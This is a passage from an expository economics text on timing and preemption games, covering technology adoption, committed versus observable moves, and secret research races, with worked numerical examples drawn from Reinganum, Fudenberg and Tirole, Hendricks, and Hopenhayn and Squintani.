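Two facts determine the players' chances of success. Let *m* be the probability that a player misses, averaged over its random choice of date, and let *n* be the number of players. A player who waits until success is certain wins exactly when all the others miss, so its expected payoff is *m* raised to the power *n* − 1. In equilibrium, every date that players use must earn the same. Adding up the payoffs of all *n* players gives a second condition, since together they receive 1 if anyone succeeds and *nc* if nobody does:

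*n* × *m*^(*n* − 1) = 1 − *m*^*n* + *nc* × *m*^*n*.

If the players share the prize when all of them fail (*c* = 1/*n*), the earliest attempt comes at an accuracy of 1/(*n* + 1). If they get nothing (*c* = 0), it comes at an accuracy equal to each player's chance of winning, because the first player to fire wins whenever it hits.

| Players | Earliest accuracy (shared prize) | Average accuracy (shared prize) | Everyone fails (shared prize) | Earliest accuracy (no prize) | Average accuracy (no prize) | Everyone fails (no prize) |
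|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 25% | 41% | 59% | 17% |
| 4 | 20% | 37% | 16% | 22% | 40% | 13% |
| 6 | 14% | 30% | 12% | 15% | 32% | 10% |

With more rivals, each player attempts harder problems and fails more often, but someone is more likely to succeed. The consolation prize also matters less, because it is less common for everyone to fail. A large consolation prize makes players bolder. If two players each receive 0.9 when both fail, their earliest attempt comes at an accuracy of 18% and they succeed only 31% of the time on average.

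Here each player wins by succeeding at the hardest problem, and a player's rank in the order of moving has no value of its own. Park and Smith instead study games in which the payoff depends only on that order, while waiting is costly. They assume that players cannot observe one another's moves, partly because this is true of some real decisions. For example, studios choose film release dates, and firms commit to entering high-technology markets, well before anyone sees the result.

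Park and Smith's other reason is that a silent player's whole strategy is the distribution *G*(*t*), so they can represent each symmetric equilibrium by a single curve, which they use to count the equilibria and find the payoffs in each. If players saw each move, every move would start a new game with its own strategies, and there would be many more equilibria.

In one example, three listeners compete in a radio contest that the second caller wins, and waiting costs the value of one prize per unit of time. If each of the other two has called with probability *g*, a listener who calls now wins with probability 2*g*(1 − *g*). In one equilibrium, listeners call gradually, at a rate that keeps this probability equal to the cost of waiting so far. If this continued, the chance of winning would reach its maximum of 1/2 at time 1/2. But everyone who had not yet called would want to call at that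 moment, and a caller in that rush would win only a third of the time.

The rush therefore comes earlier, at time 3/8, when each listener has already called with probability 1/4. A listener who calls just before the rush or joins it wins with probability 3/8, which exactly covers the cost of waiting, so the listeners gain nothing on average. In a second equilibrium, all three call immediately and each wins a third of the time at no cost. Nobody gains by waiting, because a listener who waits calls last. If instead the first and last callers win and the middle one gets nothing, the rush comes first. Each listener calls immediately with probability 3/4, and those who have not called do so gradually until time 3/8.

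Park and Smith argue that their main finding, that rushes come early and involve more players than the payoffs alone would suggest, still applies when players can see one another's moves, under a simple restriction on which equilibria to consider. But in the three-listener contest, visibility can remove the gradual equilibrium's fixed end date. If listeners could hear every call, the first caller would win nothing and the other two would call immediately, each with an even chance of winning. Before the first call, a listener is willing to wait only if each rival calls at a hazard rate of 1 per unit of time, which can continue indefinitely. The first call comes after 1/3 of a unit of time on average, compared with 0.27 when calls are silent. Listeners still gain nothing on average.

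## Adopting a new technology: dates fixed in advance and dates rivals can answer

The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but according to Hoppe the first major American steel producer adopted it only in 1964. The furnace accounted for 12% of US steel capacity in 1968 and 80% by 1980. One reason to wait is that a new technology often becomes cheaper to install, though a firm that waits risks letting its rival move first. A duellist faces a similar trade-off, since his aim improves with every step but his opponent may fire before him.

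### Profits and costs

Two identical firms, A and B, use an old technology when a better one becomes available at date 0. Each can adopt it once, at any time. *On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) describes the trade-off they face. A firm that waits loses profits it could have earned with the new technology, but it may be able to adopt at a lower cost.

In Hoppe's version, a firm's profit per year takes one of four values, depending on who has adopted. A firm earns most as the only adopter, less when both have adopted, less again when neither has, and least when only its rival has. Adopting first also raises a firm's profit by more than adopting second does. The cost of adoption starts too high for either firm to adopt at once, then falls, quickly at first and more slowly later. Both firms know all of this.

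Suppose, for example, that a firm earns nothing before it adopts, 10 million a year while it is the only adopter, and 5 million a year once both firms have adopted. The interest rate is 10% a year, and adopting at date *t* costs 100*e*^(−0.1*t*) million. This simpler case also describes two firms deciding when to enter a new market.

Let *d* = *e*^(−0.1*t*), the value at date 0 of one million received at date *t*, in millions. It falls from 1 at date 0 to 0.5 after 6.93 years and 0.25 after 13.86 years. Adopting at *t* costs 100*d* million at that date, or 100*d*² million in date-0 money. A permanent profit of 1 million a year starting at *t* is worth 10*d* million at date 0. All payoffs below are in millions of date-0 money.

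### Dates fixed in advance

In Reinganum's model the firms choose their dates at the start and cannot change them. Suppose one firm adopts at a date with discount factor *d*₁ and the other later, at a date with discount factor *d*₂. The second adopter earns 5 a year from its adoption onwards, so its payoff is

50*d*₂ − 100*d*₂².

This is largest at *d*₂ = 1/4, which is 13.86 years, and the payoff is then 12.5 − 6.25 = 6.25. The first adopter earns 10 a year until the second arrives and 5 a year afterwards:

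100 × (*d*₁ − *d*₂) + 50*d*₂ − 100*d*₁² = 100*d*₁ − 50*d*₂ − 100*d*₁².

The best choice for the firm that adopts first is *d*₁ = 1/2, or 6.93 years, whatever later date the other firm has picked. Its payoff is 50 − 12.5 − 25 = 12.5.

The same dates follow from comparing what a firm saves by waiting another year with the profit it gives up. Waiting saves about 20% of the current cost per year, half because the cost is falling and half because the firm earns interest on the money. The first adopter gives up 10 a year by waiting, so it adopts when the cost has fallen to 50. The second gives up 5 a year, so it waits until the cost is 25.

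The first adopter earns twice as much as the second, but the second cannot take its place by adopting early. If it adopts just before 6.93 years, its rival still adopts at 6.93, because the rival's date is fixed. The two firms then share the market almost from the start, and the firm that moved early pays 25 for profits worth 25, so it does better to wait and earn 6.25.

Identical firms therefore adopt at different dates. Reinganum (1981), in *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, found the same staggered pattern with any number of firms, even in the limit of infinitely many, and attributed it purely to strategic behaviour. Petrakis (1994), in *Technology Diffusion in a Differentiated Industry*, follows Quirmbach's earlier argument that the second adoption comes later simply because it adds less profit than the first, so there is less to gain from hurrying it. Petrakis's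 results support this explanation, since a planner who chose both dates to maximize total welfare would also stagger them.

The theory leaves open which firm goes first. If both aim for 6.93 years, each earns 0. Firms that have no way of settling the matter could choose their dates at random. If the rival has already adopted with probability *G*, adopting brings in 10 − 5*G* a year on average, and waiting saves 20*d* a year. A firm is indifferent between dates when the two are equal, which gives

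*G*(*t*) = 2 − 4*e*^(−0.1*t*) for *t* between 6.93 and 13.86 years.

The first adoption then comes after 8.86 years on average and the second after 11.14. Each firm's expected payoff is 6.25, because a firm that waits until 13.86 years is sure to come second and earns that amount, and every other date in the range must give the same expected payoff. So even with dates fixed in advance, a firm can expect the 12.5 only if it is already settled that it will lead.

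### When each firm sees the other adopt

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, assumed instead that each firm sees its rival adopt and can respond. Once one firm has adopted, the other no longer competes over timing, and its best adoption date is still 13.86 years. Each firm can therefore work out what it would earn by adopting first at any given date if its rival responds this way.

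| Date (years) | 0 | 2.88 | 5.11 | 6.93 | 13.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of adopting at that date | 100 | 75 | 60 | 50 | 25 |
| Payoff to the first adopter | −12.5 | 6.25 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Payoff to the second adopter | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Payoff to each if both adopt at once | −50 | −18.75 | −6 | 0 | 6.25 |

Suppose A plans to adopt at 6.93 years. If B adopts slightly earlier, A sees this and postpones adoption to 13.86 years. B then has the market to itself for almost seven years and earns nearly 12.5. A can foresee this, so it would rather adopt a little before B, and B would rather adopt a little before that.

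The undercutting stops when leading is worth no more than following, which happens when

100*d* − 100*d*² − 12.5 = 6.25.

This rearranges to *d*² − *d* + 0.1875 = 0, with solutions 0.75 and 0.25. The earlier date, *d* = 0.75, is 2.88 years. Discounted to date 0, having the market to oneself from 2.88 to 13.86 years is worth 50, and adopting at 2.88 rather than 13.86 years costs an extra 56.25 − 6.25 = 50. A firm would rather adopt second than adopt first before 2.88 years.

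One firm therefore adopts at 2.88 years and the other at 13.86, and both earn 6.25. The threat of preemption leaves the first and second mover with the same payoff, which Fudenberg and Tirole call rent equalization. The firms' combined payoff is 12.5, down from 18.75 in Reinganum's equilibrium, and the first adopter bears the whole loss. Neither firm does worse on average than if both picked dates at random, although the first adoption comes about six years earlier.

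The opposite happens in the duel, where two equally skilled players fire the first shot later, on average, if they can hear each other.

In both games the natural reply to a rival's early move is to wait, but this hurts the first mover in a duel and helps the first firm to adopt a technology. A duellist who hears a miss walks up and fires at point-blank range, so shooting early is more dangerous for the shooter. A firm that sees its rival adopt delays its own adoption, so the rival has the market to itself for longer. In the example, jumping ahead of a firm that plans to adopt at 6.93 years earns nearly 12.5 if that firm can see the move and respond, and nothing if it cannot.

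The result depends on each firm being sure that the other can adopt first. *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* (Hendricks, 1992) shows that even a small doubt about this restores some of the delay.

### What happens at the moment of preemption

The argument has a gap at 2.88 years. A firm is willing to adopt then only if waiting would let the other adopt first, but if both adopt at that moment, each loses 18.75. Ordinary random dates do not solve the problem. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, shows that the hazard rate needed to keep a firm from waiting becomes infinite as the date approaches 2.88.

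Fudenberg and Tirole treat each instant as though it contained an endless series of rounds. In each round, a firm that has not yet adopted does so with probability (*L* − *F*)/(*L* − *M*), where *L*, *F* and *M* are the payoffs to leading, following and adopting together. At 5.11 years this probability would be 5.25/17.5, or 30%, and the firms would adopt together about 18% of the time. At 2.88 years *L* equals *F*, so the probability and the chance of adopting together both shrink to zero, and each firm goes first half the time.

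To address whether this describes anything real, Steg lets firms move only at separate dates, such as the first of each month. This version has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, and its outcome approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's as the gaps between dates shrink. It also has equilibria in which the firms take turns having the chance to adopt, whose outcomes need not converge as the gaps shrink.

### When both firms wait

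In the example, a firm has nothing to lose before it adopts. Suppose instead that each firm earns 3 million a year while both use the old technology, and that its earnings fall to zero if only its rival adopts. Everything else stays the same.

With dates fixed in advance, the first firm now adopts at 10.5 years and the second at 13.86. If the firms can see each other adopt, preemption at 2.88 years is still an equilibrium, by the same calculation as before. There is also an equilibrium in which both firms wait and adopt together at 23 years, when the cost has fallen to 10.

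| Old technology earns 3 a year | First adoption | Second adoption | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates fixed in advance | 10.5 | 13.9 | 29.75 and 25.75 |
| Moves seen, preemption | 2.9 | 13.9 | 13.75 each |
| Moves seen, late joint adoption | 23.0 | 23.0 | 31 each |

Firms can sustain joint adoption because each can see when the other adopts alone. A firm that adopts alone before 13.86 years has the market to itself only until then, when its rival follows. The most it can earn this way is 29.75, less than the 31 it earns by waiting. If it adopts alone after 13.86 years, its rival follows immediately, so it gains no lead.

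The plan to wait together fails if the firms cannot see each other's moves. If A is committed to year 23, or cannot see what B is doing, B can adopt at 10.5 years, keep the market to itself for over twelve years and earn 37.25. Fudenberg and Tirole contrast waiting together with Reinganum's result, in which firms that fix their dates in advance always adopt at different times.

The general condition is that the best payoff from adopting together is at least as high as the best payoff from adopting first and having the rival follow at its own best date. With the cost function used here, this means that the extra profit from being the only adopter rather than one of two must be no more than twice what a firm still using the old technology loses when its rival adopts. In the example, the extra profit is 10 − 5 = 5 and the loss is 3, so the condition holds. If the old technology earned only 2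 a year, the condition would fail. It can never hold if a rival's adoption doesn't reduce the other firm's profit while that firm still uses the old technology, as in the original example.

Hendricks adds that the firms are more likely to wait together when the second would respond quickly, because the first adopter would then have little time as the only user of the technology and little to gain from moving early.

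When the condition does hold, there are many equilibria. In the example, the firms could settle on any joint date from 15.5 to 23 years. Steg found other equilibria in which the firms plan a late joint date, but from some earlier point each may adopt at any moment with a small hazard rate. The risk of being left behind then exactly offsets the gain from waiting, and the payoffs can fall anywhere between 13.75 and 29.75. Hendricks reports that Fudenberg and Tirole gave several reasons to expect the latest joint date, which is best for both firms.

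That seems plausible for two firms that trust each other's restraint, but the preemption equilibrium is just as consistent with the firms' incentives. It leaves each firm with less than half of the 30 it would have earned from the old technology if the new one had never appeared.

In this example, letting the firms see each other's moves can bring the first adoption forward by more than seven years or delay it by more than twelve, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

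### When a firm can bind itself

Hendricks notes that other economists rejected fixed dates as a description of technology adoption, because a firm that can see its rival adopt will want to respond. Fixed dates are a more reasonable assumption when a firm learns of its rival's move late or cannot easily change its own plans.

If rivals never see each other's adoptions, the game works as if dates were fixed in advance, and a long enough delay in the news has the same effect. In the original example, suppose A is due to adopt at 6.93 years and B considers adopting first. B gains only if it adopts after 2.88 years, since before then it is better to come second, and only if A hears about it before 6.93 years and cancels its own adoption. If news takes more than 4.05 years to arrive, no date meets both conditions, and Reinganum's outcome is an equilibrium again. If A cannot cancel its order during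 the final year, it must hear a year earlier, so a delay of about three years would be enough.

A contract can also hold a firm to its date. If B adopts first, A earns 0 by adopting at 6.93 years as planned and 6.25 million by postponing, both valued at date 0. A's date is therefore credible only if breaking the contract would cost A at least 6.25 million at date 0, or 12.5 million at 6.93 years. Petrakis argues more generally that committing to a date makes sense only if changing the plan later is prohibitively expensive, as it can be when a technology takes years of preparation to bring into use.

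One firm's commitment is enough to prevent preemption, provided the other firm knows about it. If A publicly commits to adopting at 6.93 years and B remains free to choose, B has no reason to adopt first and waits until 13.86 years. A earns 12.5, twice what it would get under preemption, and B still earns 6.25. But if both commit to 6.93, each earns nothing. Each firm would like to be the one that commits, so they may compete to commit first.

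Sun (2025), in *To Commit or Not to Commit in Product-Innovation Timing Games*, lets the firms choose whether to commit. In this model, waiting brings a better product rather than a lower cost, and each firm pays for research until it enters the market. The firms enter at different dates whether both, one or neither can commit. If only one can, it earns more than its rival, whichever enters first.

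Sun works out one case in which entering second is better. If both firms commit to their entry dates, the second entrant earns about six times as much as the first. If only one firm can commit, it chooses to go second but names an earlier date than it would if both had committed. Its rival then enters earlier too, with a poorer product, which is what the committed firm wants.

Which firms commit depends on the order of decisions. If the firms first decide whether to commit, and learn each other's decision before choosing dates, both commit. If each firm must either name a date immediately or wait and respond to its rival, one commits and the other waits. Both committing is also an equilibrium in this second case, but Sun excludes it because it relies on dominated strategies, meaning those for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.

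Preemption hurts the firms, but it may not hurt others. Petrakis compares the dates that firms choose with the dates that would maximize total welfare, taking as given how the firms compete on price or quantity. When firms can commit, the first adopter always moves too late, because part of the gain from its lower costs goes to customers. Under preemption, it may move too early if the two firms' products are close substitutes.

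A government might therefore want to subsidize the first adopter in an industry where plans are hard to change, and tax it in an otherwise identical industry where they are easy to change. The second firm adopts at the same date in both industries, because its rival has already adopted by then.

### More than two firms

When three or more firms can see each other's moves, they can end up adopting at the same time without any agreement to wait. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014, *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*) study firms that earn a constant profit until they adopt. Adding a third firm to the original example makes the effect easy to see.

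Suppose a sole adopter earns 10 a year, two adopters earn 5 each and three earn 4 each. The last firm adopts at 16.1 years, when the cost has fallen to 20, and its payoff is 4. Two firms compete to be second, which brings the second adoption forward to 12 years. All three compete to be first, and the first adoption comes at 3.6 years.

If two adopters earn 8 each instead of 5, being second is much better than being third, and competition for second place brings the second adoption forward to 5.1 years. A firm could adopt even earlier and earn 10 instead of 8 while it was alone, but that short gain would not cover the higher cost of adopting sooner. Two firms therefore adopt together at 5.1 years, and the third follows at 16.1 years. Raising the profit of two adopters has delayed the first adoption and hastened the second.

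With this cost function, the first two adoptions coincide whenever yearly profit falls at least as much when the number of adopters rises from two to three as when it rises from one to two. If the firms had fixed their dates in advance, they would have adopted at 6.9, 9.2 and 16.1 years. When firms can see each other's moves, the intense race to be second leaves them no reason to race to be first.

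Clusters can be larger and can occur in the middle of the sequence. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler give a five-firm example in which yearly profits fall from 340 for a sole adopter to 270 each when all five have adopted. If each adopter earns 300 when three have adopted, all five firms adopt at different dates. If each earns 308, the second and third firms adopt together, and if each earns 316, the first three do.

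In all these cases every firm earns the same as the last one to adopt. Fudenberg and Tirole had found that this rent equalization does not extend to general markets with more than two firms. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler recover it by assuming that a firm's profit before adopting does not depend on how many others have adopted. They also assume that if several firms try to adopt at the same instant, one succeeds and the others can reconsider, which prevents firms from adopting simultaneously by accident.

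Several studies of cash machines in banks, optical scanners in grocery stores and computer-controlled machine tools found that firms adopt sooner once a rival has. The researchers concluded that firms or their customers were learning from the earlier adopters. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler argue from their result that competition to be the next adopter could produce the same pattern without any learning.

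Direct evidence of preemption is thin. The best case in Hoppe's survey is Genesove's study of American daily newspapers, which were switching to offset printing in the 1960s. Where one of two papers in a market had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new presses than papers elsewhere. The theory predicts this for a firm with no rival left to preempt, although a town that has lost a newspaper may differ in other ways that discourage investment. Karshenas and Stoneman studied machine tools in Britain and found that firm size and expectations mattered a good deal, but found little evidence that a firm's place in the order of adoption did.

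## Racing when each side's progress is private

In the adoption models, a firm knows its rival's costs and profits, so it can work out when the rival will be willing to move. Real firms often lack this knowledge. For example, a laboratory sees a competitor's patent but not the years of experiments behind it. In the races below, the first move is noisy and ends the race, but each side's readiness stays secret.

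### How long to let an idea mature

Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2015), in *Researcher’s Dilemma*, model two researchers who each have an idea at a random time. The idea becomes more valuable as it matures, but only the first to publish gets the credit. Neither researcher knows whether the other has an idea until one of them publishes.

Charles Darwin had to decide when to publish his theory without seeing how far a rival had got. In 1856 he learned of a paper by Alfred Russel Wallace on the origin of species, and he was torn between completing a full account of his theory and rushing out a short one. He decided to publish a sketch only in 1858, when a parcel from Wallace showed him that he was about to lose priority.

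Suppose A's idea is worth 1 − *e*^(−*m*) after maturing for *m* years, so its value starts at 0 and approaches 1. A discounts the future at a rate *r* of 0.1 a year. B has ideas at a hazard rate *μ* and lets each one mature for the same length of time, so B also publishes at hazard rate *μ* once the race is under way.

By waiting slightly longer, A raises the present value of the idea at a proportional rate of 1/(*e*^*m* − 1) − *r*, and risks losing all of it at the rate *μ*. A should publish when the two rates are equal, which happens at

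*m* = ln(1 + 1/(*μ* + *r*)).

The idea is then worth 1/(1 + *μ* + *r*). With no rival, A waits 2.40 years and publishes an idea worth 0.91. If *μ* is 0.4, A waits 1.10 years and the idea is worth 0.67. Adding rivals has the same effect as making one rival faster. With two rivals who each have ideas at a rate of 0.4, A waits 0.75 years. With ten such rivals, A waits 0.22 years and the idea is worth 0.20.

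If B follows the same rule, this is the only equilibrium. They cannot both wait longer in equilibrium, even though each has less to fear from a slower rival. If both waited slightly more than 1.10 years for their earliest ideas, they would be willing to do so only if later ideas matured for longer still. The delays would eventually exceed 2.40 years, which is longer than either would wait even without a rival.

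If both had an idea at the same moment and knew it, each would want to publish just before the other, so neither would wait and the idea would be worthless when it appeared. Secrecy prevents this because A is never sure that a rival exists.

Bobtcheff and colleagues also let the rate at which ideas arrive change over time and differ between researchers. If ideas arrive faster and faster, later ideas mature for less time, so progress in finding ideas can lower the quality of published work. A researcher who has ideas more often than the rival also lets them mature for longer, because the rival is less of a threat. If A has ideas at a rate of 0.6 and B at 0.2, for example, A's delay settles at about 1.47 years and B's at 0.89.

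In one version of the model, better-prepared papers get through peer review faster. Impatient researchers, such as assistant professors hoping for tenure, then wait longer before submitting, because getting stuck in review hurts them more. A more efficient review process can also increase the total time from idea to publication. This can happen if reviewers become better at fixing weak papers, which leads researchers to submit sooner, and ideas also arrive faster.

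### A rival who may not exist yet

The value of an idea may instead depend on the date, for example because it needs a technology that is still getting cheaper. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2010) study this case in *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*. Each player discovers the opportunity at a random, secret time, and someone who discovers it late can use it just as well as someone who has known about it for years.

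In a variant of the adoption example, the cost of entry and the interest rate are unchanged, but there is room for only one firm, which earns 10 million a year forever while the other earns nothing. A firm with no rival would enter after 6.93 years and make a net profit of 25 million, discounted to date 0. If two firms knew from the start that both could enter, one would enter immediately, when the profits only just cover the cost.

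Suppose instead that each firm that has not yet discovered the market has a 10% chance per year of doing so. The value of entering first grows quickly at first, but after 4.05 years its growth rate has fallen to 10% a year. From then on, the gain from waiting is smaller than the risk that the rival discovers the market and enters, so a firm that discovers the market after that point enters at once.

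A firm that discovers the market earlier would like to wait until 4.05 years, but if both firms did that, each would try to enter just before the other, so they spread out their entry dates. Entering at 4.05 years is worth 22.2 million if the rival has not entered, which has a probability of two thirds, so the expected payoff is 14.8 million. Entering first at 2.0 years is already worth that much, and no firm enters earlier. Between the two dates, the probability that a given firm has entered rises at the rate that gives every entry date the same expected payoff.

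| Chance per year of discovering the market | Earliest entry (years) | Entry at once after (years) | Payoff to a firm that knows of the market from the start (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 6.9 | 6.9 | 25 |
| 2% | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.0 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 4.1 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Rival known to be ready | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Secrecy therefore preserves part of the profit that open preemption would destroy, and preserves more of it when a rival is less likely. When discoveries are very rare, a firm behaves almost like the first adopter in Reinganum's model, and when they are very frequent, the outcome approaches the one Fudenberg and Tirole found.

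In the 10% case, neither firm enters in the first two years. The combined hazard rate of a first entry then jumps to about 71% a year and falls to 20% by 4.05 years. After that, it stays constant if discoveries keep arriving at the same rate and rises if they speed up. From this, Bobtcheff and Mariotti predict a U-shaped path for patenting in a new field.

A firm can also infer different things from a rival's silence at different times. After two years, there is an 18% chance that a rival who has not entered knows about the market and is waiting. After three years the chance is 4%, because a rival who knew would probably have entered by then. After 4.05 years it is zero. A can then be certain that B has not discovered the market, but A still enters immediately, because B could discover it at any moment and would also enter at once.

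### Doubts about a rival's ability

In Hendricks's model, both firms know about the technology from the start, but either may be an imitator, which can adopt it only after someone else has shown how. Each firm knows whether it is an imitator but not whether its rival is.

Even a small doubt of this kind undermines immediate preemption. In the original adoption example, one firm adopts at 2.88 years, and both firms earn 6.25 million instead of the 12.5 million that a first adopter could earn by waiting until 6.93 years. Suppose A is due to adopt at 2.88 years but does not. If B is certain that A can adopt, B thinks A has made a mistake and adopts at the next opportunity. If B has any doubt, it concludes that A must be an imitator, sees no need to hurry, and waits until 6.93 years. A benefits from this delay, so it has a reason to behave like an imitator even when it is not one.

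In equilibrium, all firms that can innovate wait for a while after 2.88 years, then adopt at random dates no later than 6.93 years. The longer a firm goes without adopting, the more it looks like an imitator.

An arbitrarily small doubt can preserve some profit, but in this example a small doubt preserves little. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is an imitator. A firm that waits until 6.93 years then earns 12.5 million if the rival is an imitator and 6.25 million otherwise, or about 6.9 million on average. It must expect the same profit from every other date it might choose, so the earliest adoption comes at 3.05 years, two months later than without the doubt. Half of all firms have adopted by 3.2 years.

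Hendricks works out a case in which a small doubt achieves much more. Suppose that the payoff to adopting first rises by *a* a year and the payoff to adopting second by *b* a year, where *b* is smaller. The payoff to the second adopter rises if it loses money while its rival is ahead, since a later first adoption makes that period shorter. If *T* is the time from the preemption date to the best date for a first adopter, and *q* is the chance that the rival is an imitator, both firms hold off for

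*T* × *q*^((*a* − *b*)/*a*).

When *q* is 1%, this is 1% of *T* if the second adopter's payoff does not rise, 10% if it rises half as fast as the first adopter's, and 63% if it rises nine tenths as fast.

As the doubt disappears, the outcome approaches immediate preemption, with each firm equally likely to go first. Hendricks's model gives another reason for the outcome that Fudenberg and Tirole derived with their series of instantaneous rounds. It also suggests that immediate preemption may be rare in practice, since firms are seldom certain of a rival's abilities. As evidence, Hendricks cites an experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey in which two people took turns either to end a game or to let the stakes grow. Theory predicts that the first player ends the game immediately, but this happened in only 37 of 662 games. McKelvey and Palfrey could explain the results well by assuming that subjects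 saw a small chance of facing an altruist.

### When progress continues in secret

In the models so far, each player has at most one secret, either an idea or an ability. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study a race in which two firms keep improving their own versions of an invention. Improvements of random size arrive at random times, and each firm knows the value of its own version but not the other's. Either firm can end the race at any time by patenting its version.

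The only thing A learns about B is that B has not patented yet. Hopenhayn and Squintani find equilibria in which A does not have to consider B's whole history or the chain of beliefs each firm holds about the other. Each firm patents as soon as its invention is worth at least *z*(*t*), a threshold that is the same for both firms and falls over time. An invention never loses value, so if B's is below today's threshold, it was also below every earlier, higher one. A therefore learns no more from B's past silence than from B's silence now. If *F*(*t*, *y*) is the probability that a firm's invention is worth at most *y* at time *t*, A believes that B's is worth at most *y* with probability *F*(*t*, *y*)/*F*(*t*, *z*(*t*)).

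The threshold falls because B's silence becomes more worrying the longer it lasts. Early on, B has probably made little progress. After a long silence, B's invention has probably improved several times but not quite enough to patent, so it is likely to be just below the threshold, and B's next improvement will end the race.

Suppose that each firm makes an improvement every five years on average. The sizes of the improvements are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 million. The interest rate is 10%, research costs nothing, and the firm that patents first gets the full value of its invention while the other gets nothing.

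- A firm with no rival expects to gain 0.2 million from another year's work, and gives up a year's interest by waiting. It patents when its invention is worth 2 million.
- At the start of a race, the threshold is 1.29 million. B begins with nothing, so it can end the race only with a single improvement worth more than that. The chance of this is about 5.5% a year.
- In the long run the threshold falls to 0.67 million. A then acts as if any improvement by B will end the race, which has a hazard rate of 20% a year.

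At dates in between, A faces the risk that B improves its invention past the threshold, or that the threshold falls to the current value of B's invention. In equilibrium, the threshold falls at a rate that makes each firm just willing to stop when its own invention reaches it.

If the firms could see each other's inventions, and a firm that had just made an improvement could patent before the other reacted, the threshold would be 0.67 million from the first day. At any higher threshold, once both inventions came close to it, each firm would see that its rival's next improvement would end the race, so it would patent a little earlier and the threshold would unravel. When progress is private, neither firm knows when the other is close, which slows the unravelling. On average, the race lasts 4.4 years when progress is public and between 4.4 and 6.4 years when it is private.

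Hopenhayn and Squintani prove, for a general class of payoffs, that the race is shorter on average when progress is public. The public race has several equilibria, because if one firm stops the other wants to stop too, and the result holds even for the longest of them. Two firms that pooled their information and shared the proceeds as a team would wait longer than competitors in either race. In the example, they would not patent until the better invention was worth more than 2 million. Secrecy therefore brings competitors closer to what would be best for them jointly. The comparison with the team is less general, because if the winner's invention also affects how much the loser earns, the team may want to stop sooner than the competitors do in the early part of the race.

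The firms' gain may harm others. Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that the same reasoning applies to firms that secretly prepare to enter a market, where the delay probably hurts consumers. A subsidy for preparation lengthens the delay by making it cheaper to wait, while a subsidy for entry shortens it.

### When stronger patents slow disclosure

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, stronger patents can delay the disclosure of inventions. A stronger patent raises the reward for making an invention public now, but it also raises the value of improving the invention further.

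Suppose that the patent holder captures a share *α* of the invention's value, that developing the invention after patenting costs *c*₀, and that research costs *c* a year. With the interest rate and the rate of improvements from the last example, the long-run threshold, in millions, is

0.67 + *c*₀/*α* − *c*/(0.3*α*).

Development costs raise the threshold, because a firm wants a better invention before it pays them. Research costs lower it, because a firm that patents can stop paying them. A stronger patent weakens both effects by making the costs smaller relative to the value of the invention. If a year of research costs more than 30% of the development cost, the effect of research costs is larger, so a stronger patent raises the threshold. For example, if research costs 60,000 a year and development costs 50,000, raising the inventor's share from half to the whole value raises the threshold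 from 0.37 to 0.52 million, and firms keep their inventions secret for longer. If development is the main expense, a stronger patent speeds up disclosure.

This delay might benefit the public, since inventions released later are better. Bobtcheff and colleagues describe a later model by Hopenhayn and Squintani that has the opposite policy implication. In that model, each invention builds on previous patents, and weaker patents lead firms to wait longer before patenting, which can benefit society.

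Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that their comparison of public and private races could help explain why American firms began patenting faster in the mid-1980s, when industrial espionage was becoming easier. They also note that firms in older industries, such as chemicals and mechanical engineering, take out many patents that receive few citations, while computing and communications firms take out fewer that receive more. This fits the model if researchers in older fields know better how far their competitors have got. Both patterns have other possible causes, and Hopenhayn and Squintani present espionage as an addition to the usual explanations for the rise in patenting, such as a change in American law that favoured patent holders. Bobtcheff and colleagues warn that a rise in patenting may reflect only a more intense race, rather than more productive research.

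### Does secrecy make a race more frantic?

To find how secrecy affects when A publishes, we should compare it with a race in which A can see what B is doing. One would expect secrecy to make A publish sooner, since a researcher who cannot see any rivals has to allow for the possibility that one is about to publish. In the maturing example, A publishes after 1.10 years under secrecy and would wait 2.40 years without a rival, but that difference includes the effect of having a rival at all.

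Suppose A can see when B gets an idea. A new idea is worthless at first, so A can wait until B gets one and then publish immediately without losing priority. If B gets no idea within 2.40 years, A publishes at that point.

| What A knows | How long A's idea matures (years) | Value of the idea when A publishes |
|---|---|---|
| There is no rival | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| B has ideas at a rate of 0.4 a year, and A sees when | 1.54 on average | 0.69 on average |
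| B has ideas at a rate of 0.4 a year, in secret | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| B had an idea at the same moment as A | 0 | 0 |

Secrecy hastens publication here by about five months on average. When ideas are visible, A doesn't need to guard against B until B has an idea, whereas under secrecy A has to do so the whole time. But the ideas published under secrecy are almost as good, and the first researcher to have an idea does slightly better, with an average payoff after discounting of 0.60, compared with 0.57 when ideas are visible. With visible ideas, B has an idea before A is ready to publish in 62% of cases, and A sometimes has to publish an idea that has barely begun to mature.

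The market with room for one firm gives a similar result. If each firm has a 10% chance per year of discovering the market, the first entry comes after 5.5 years on average when discoveries are secret. If firms could see each other's discoveries, it would come after 6.1 years, even though one firm would enter as soon as both were known to be ready.

In these two examples, A may be alone in the race for some time, and secrecy hastens the first move because A cannot see that it is alone. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's race, both firms work on the invention from the first day, and both know it. Seeing the rival's progress would never show a firm that it is alone, but it would show when the rival is close, so secrecy slows the race. Doubt also slows the race in Hendricks's model, where a firm without doubt would be certain that its rival can adopt.

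The claim that secrecy makes races more frantic therefore holds only if competitors would often find, without secrecy, that they had no rival yet. That may be true of a small company with an unusual idea. Two large firms that have announced that they are working on the same product already know they have a rival, and seeing each other's progress, rather than secrecy, is likely to make them rush.

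### Choosing what to reveal and what to find out

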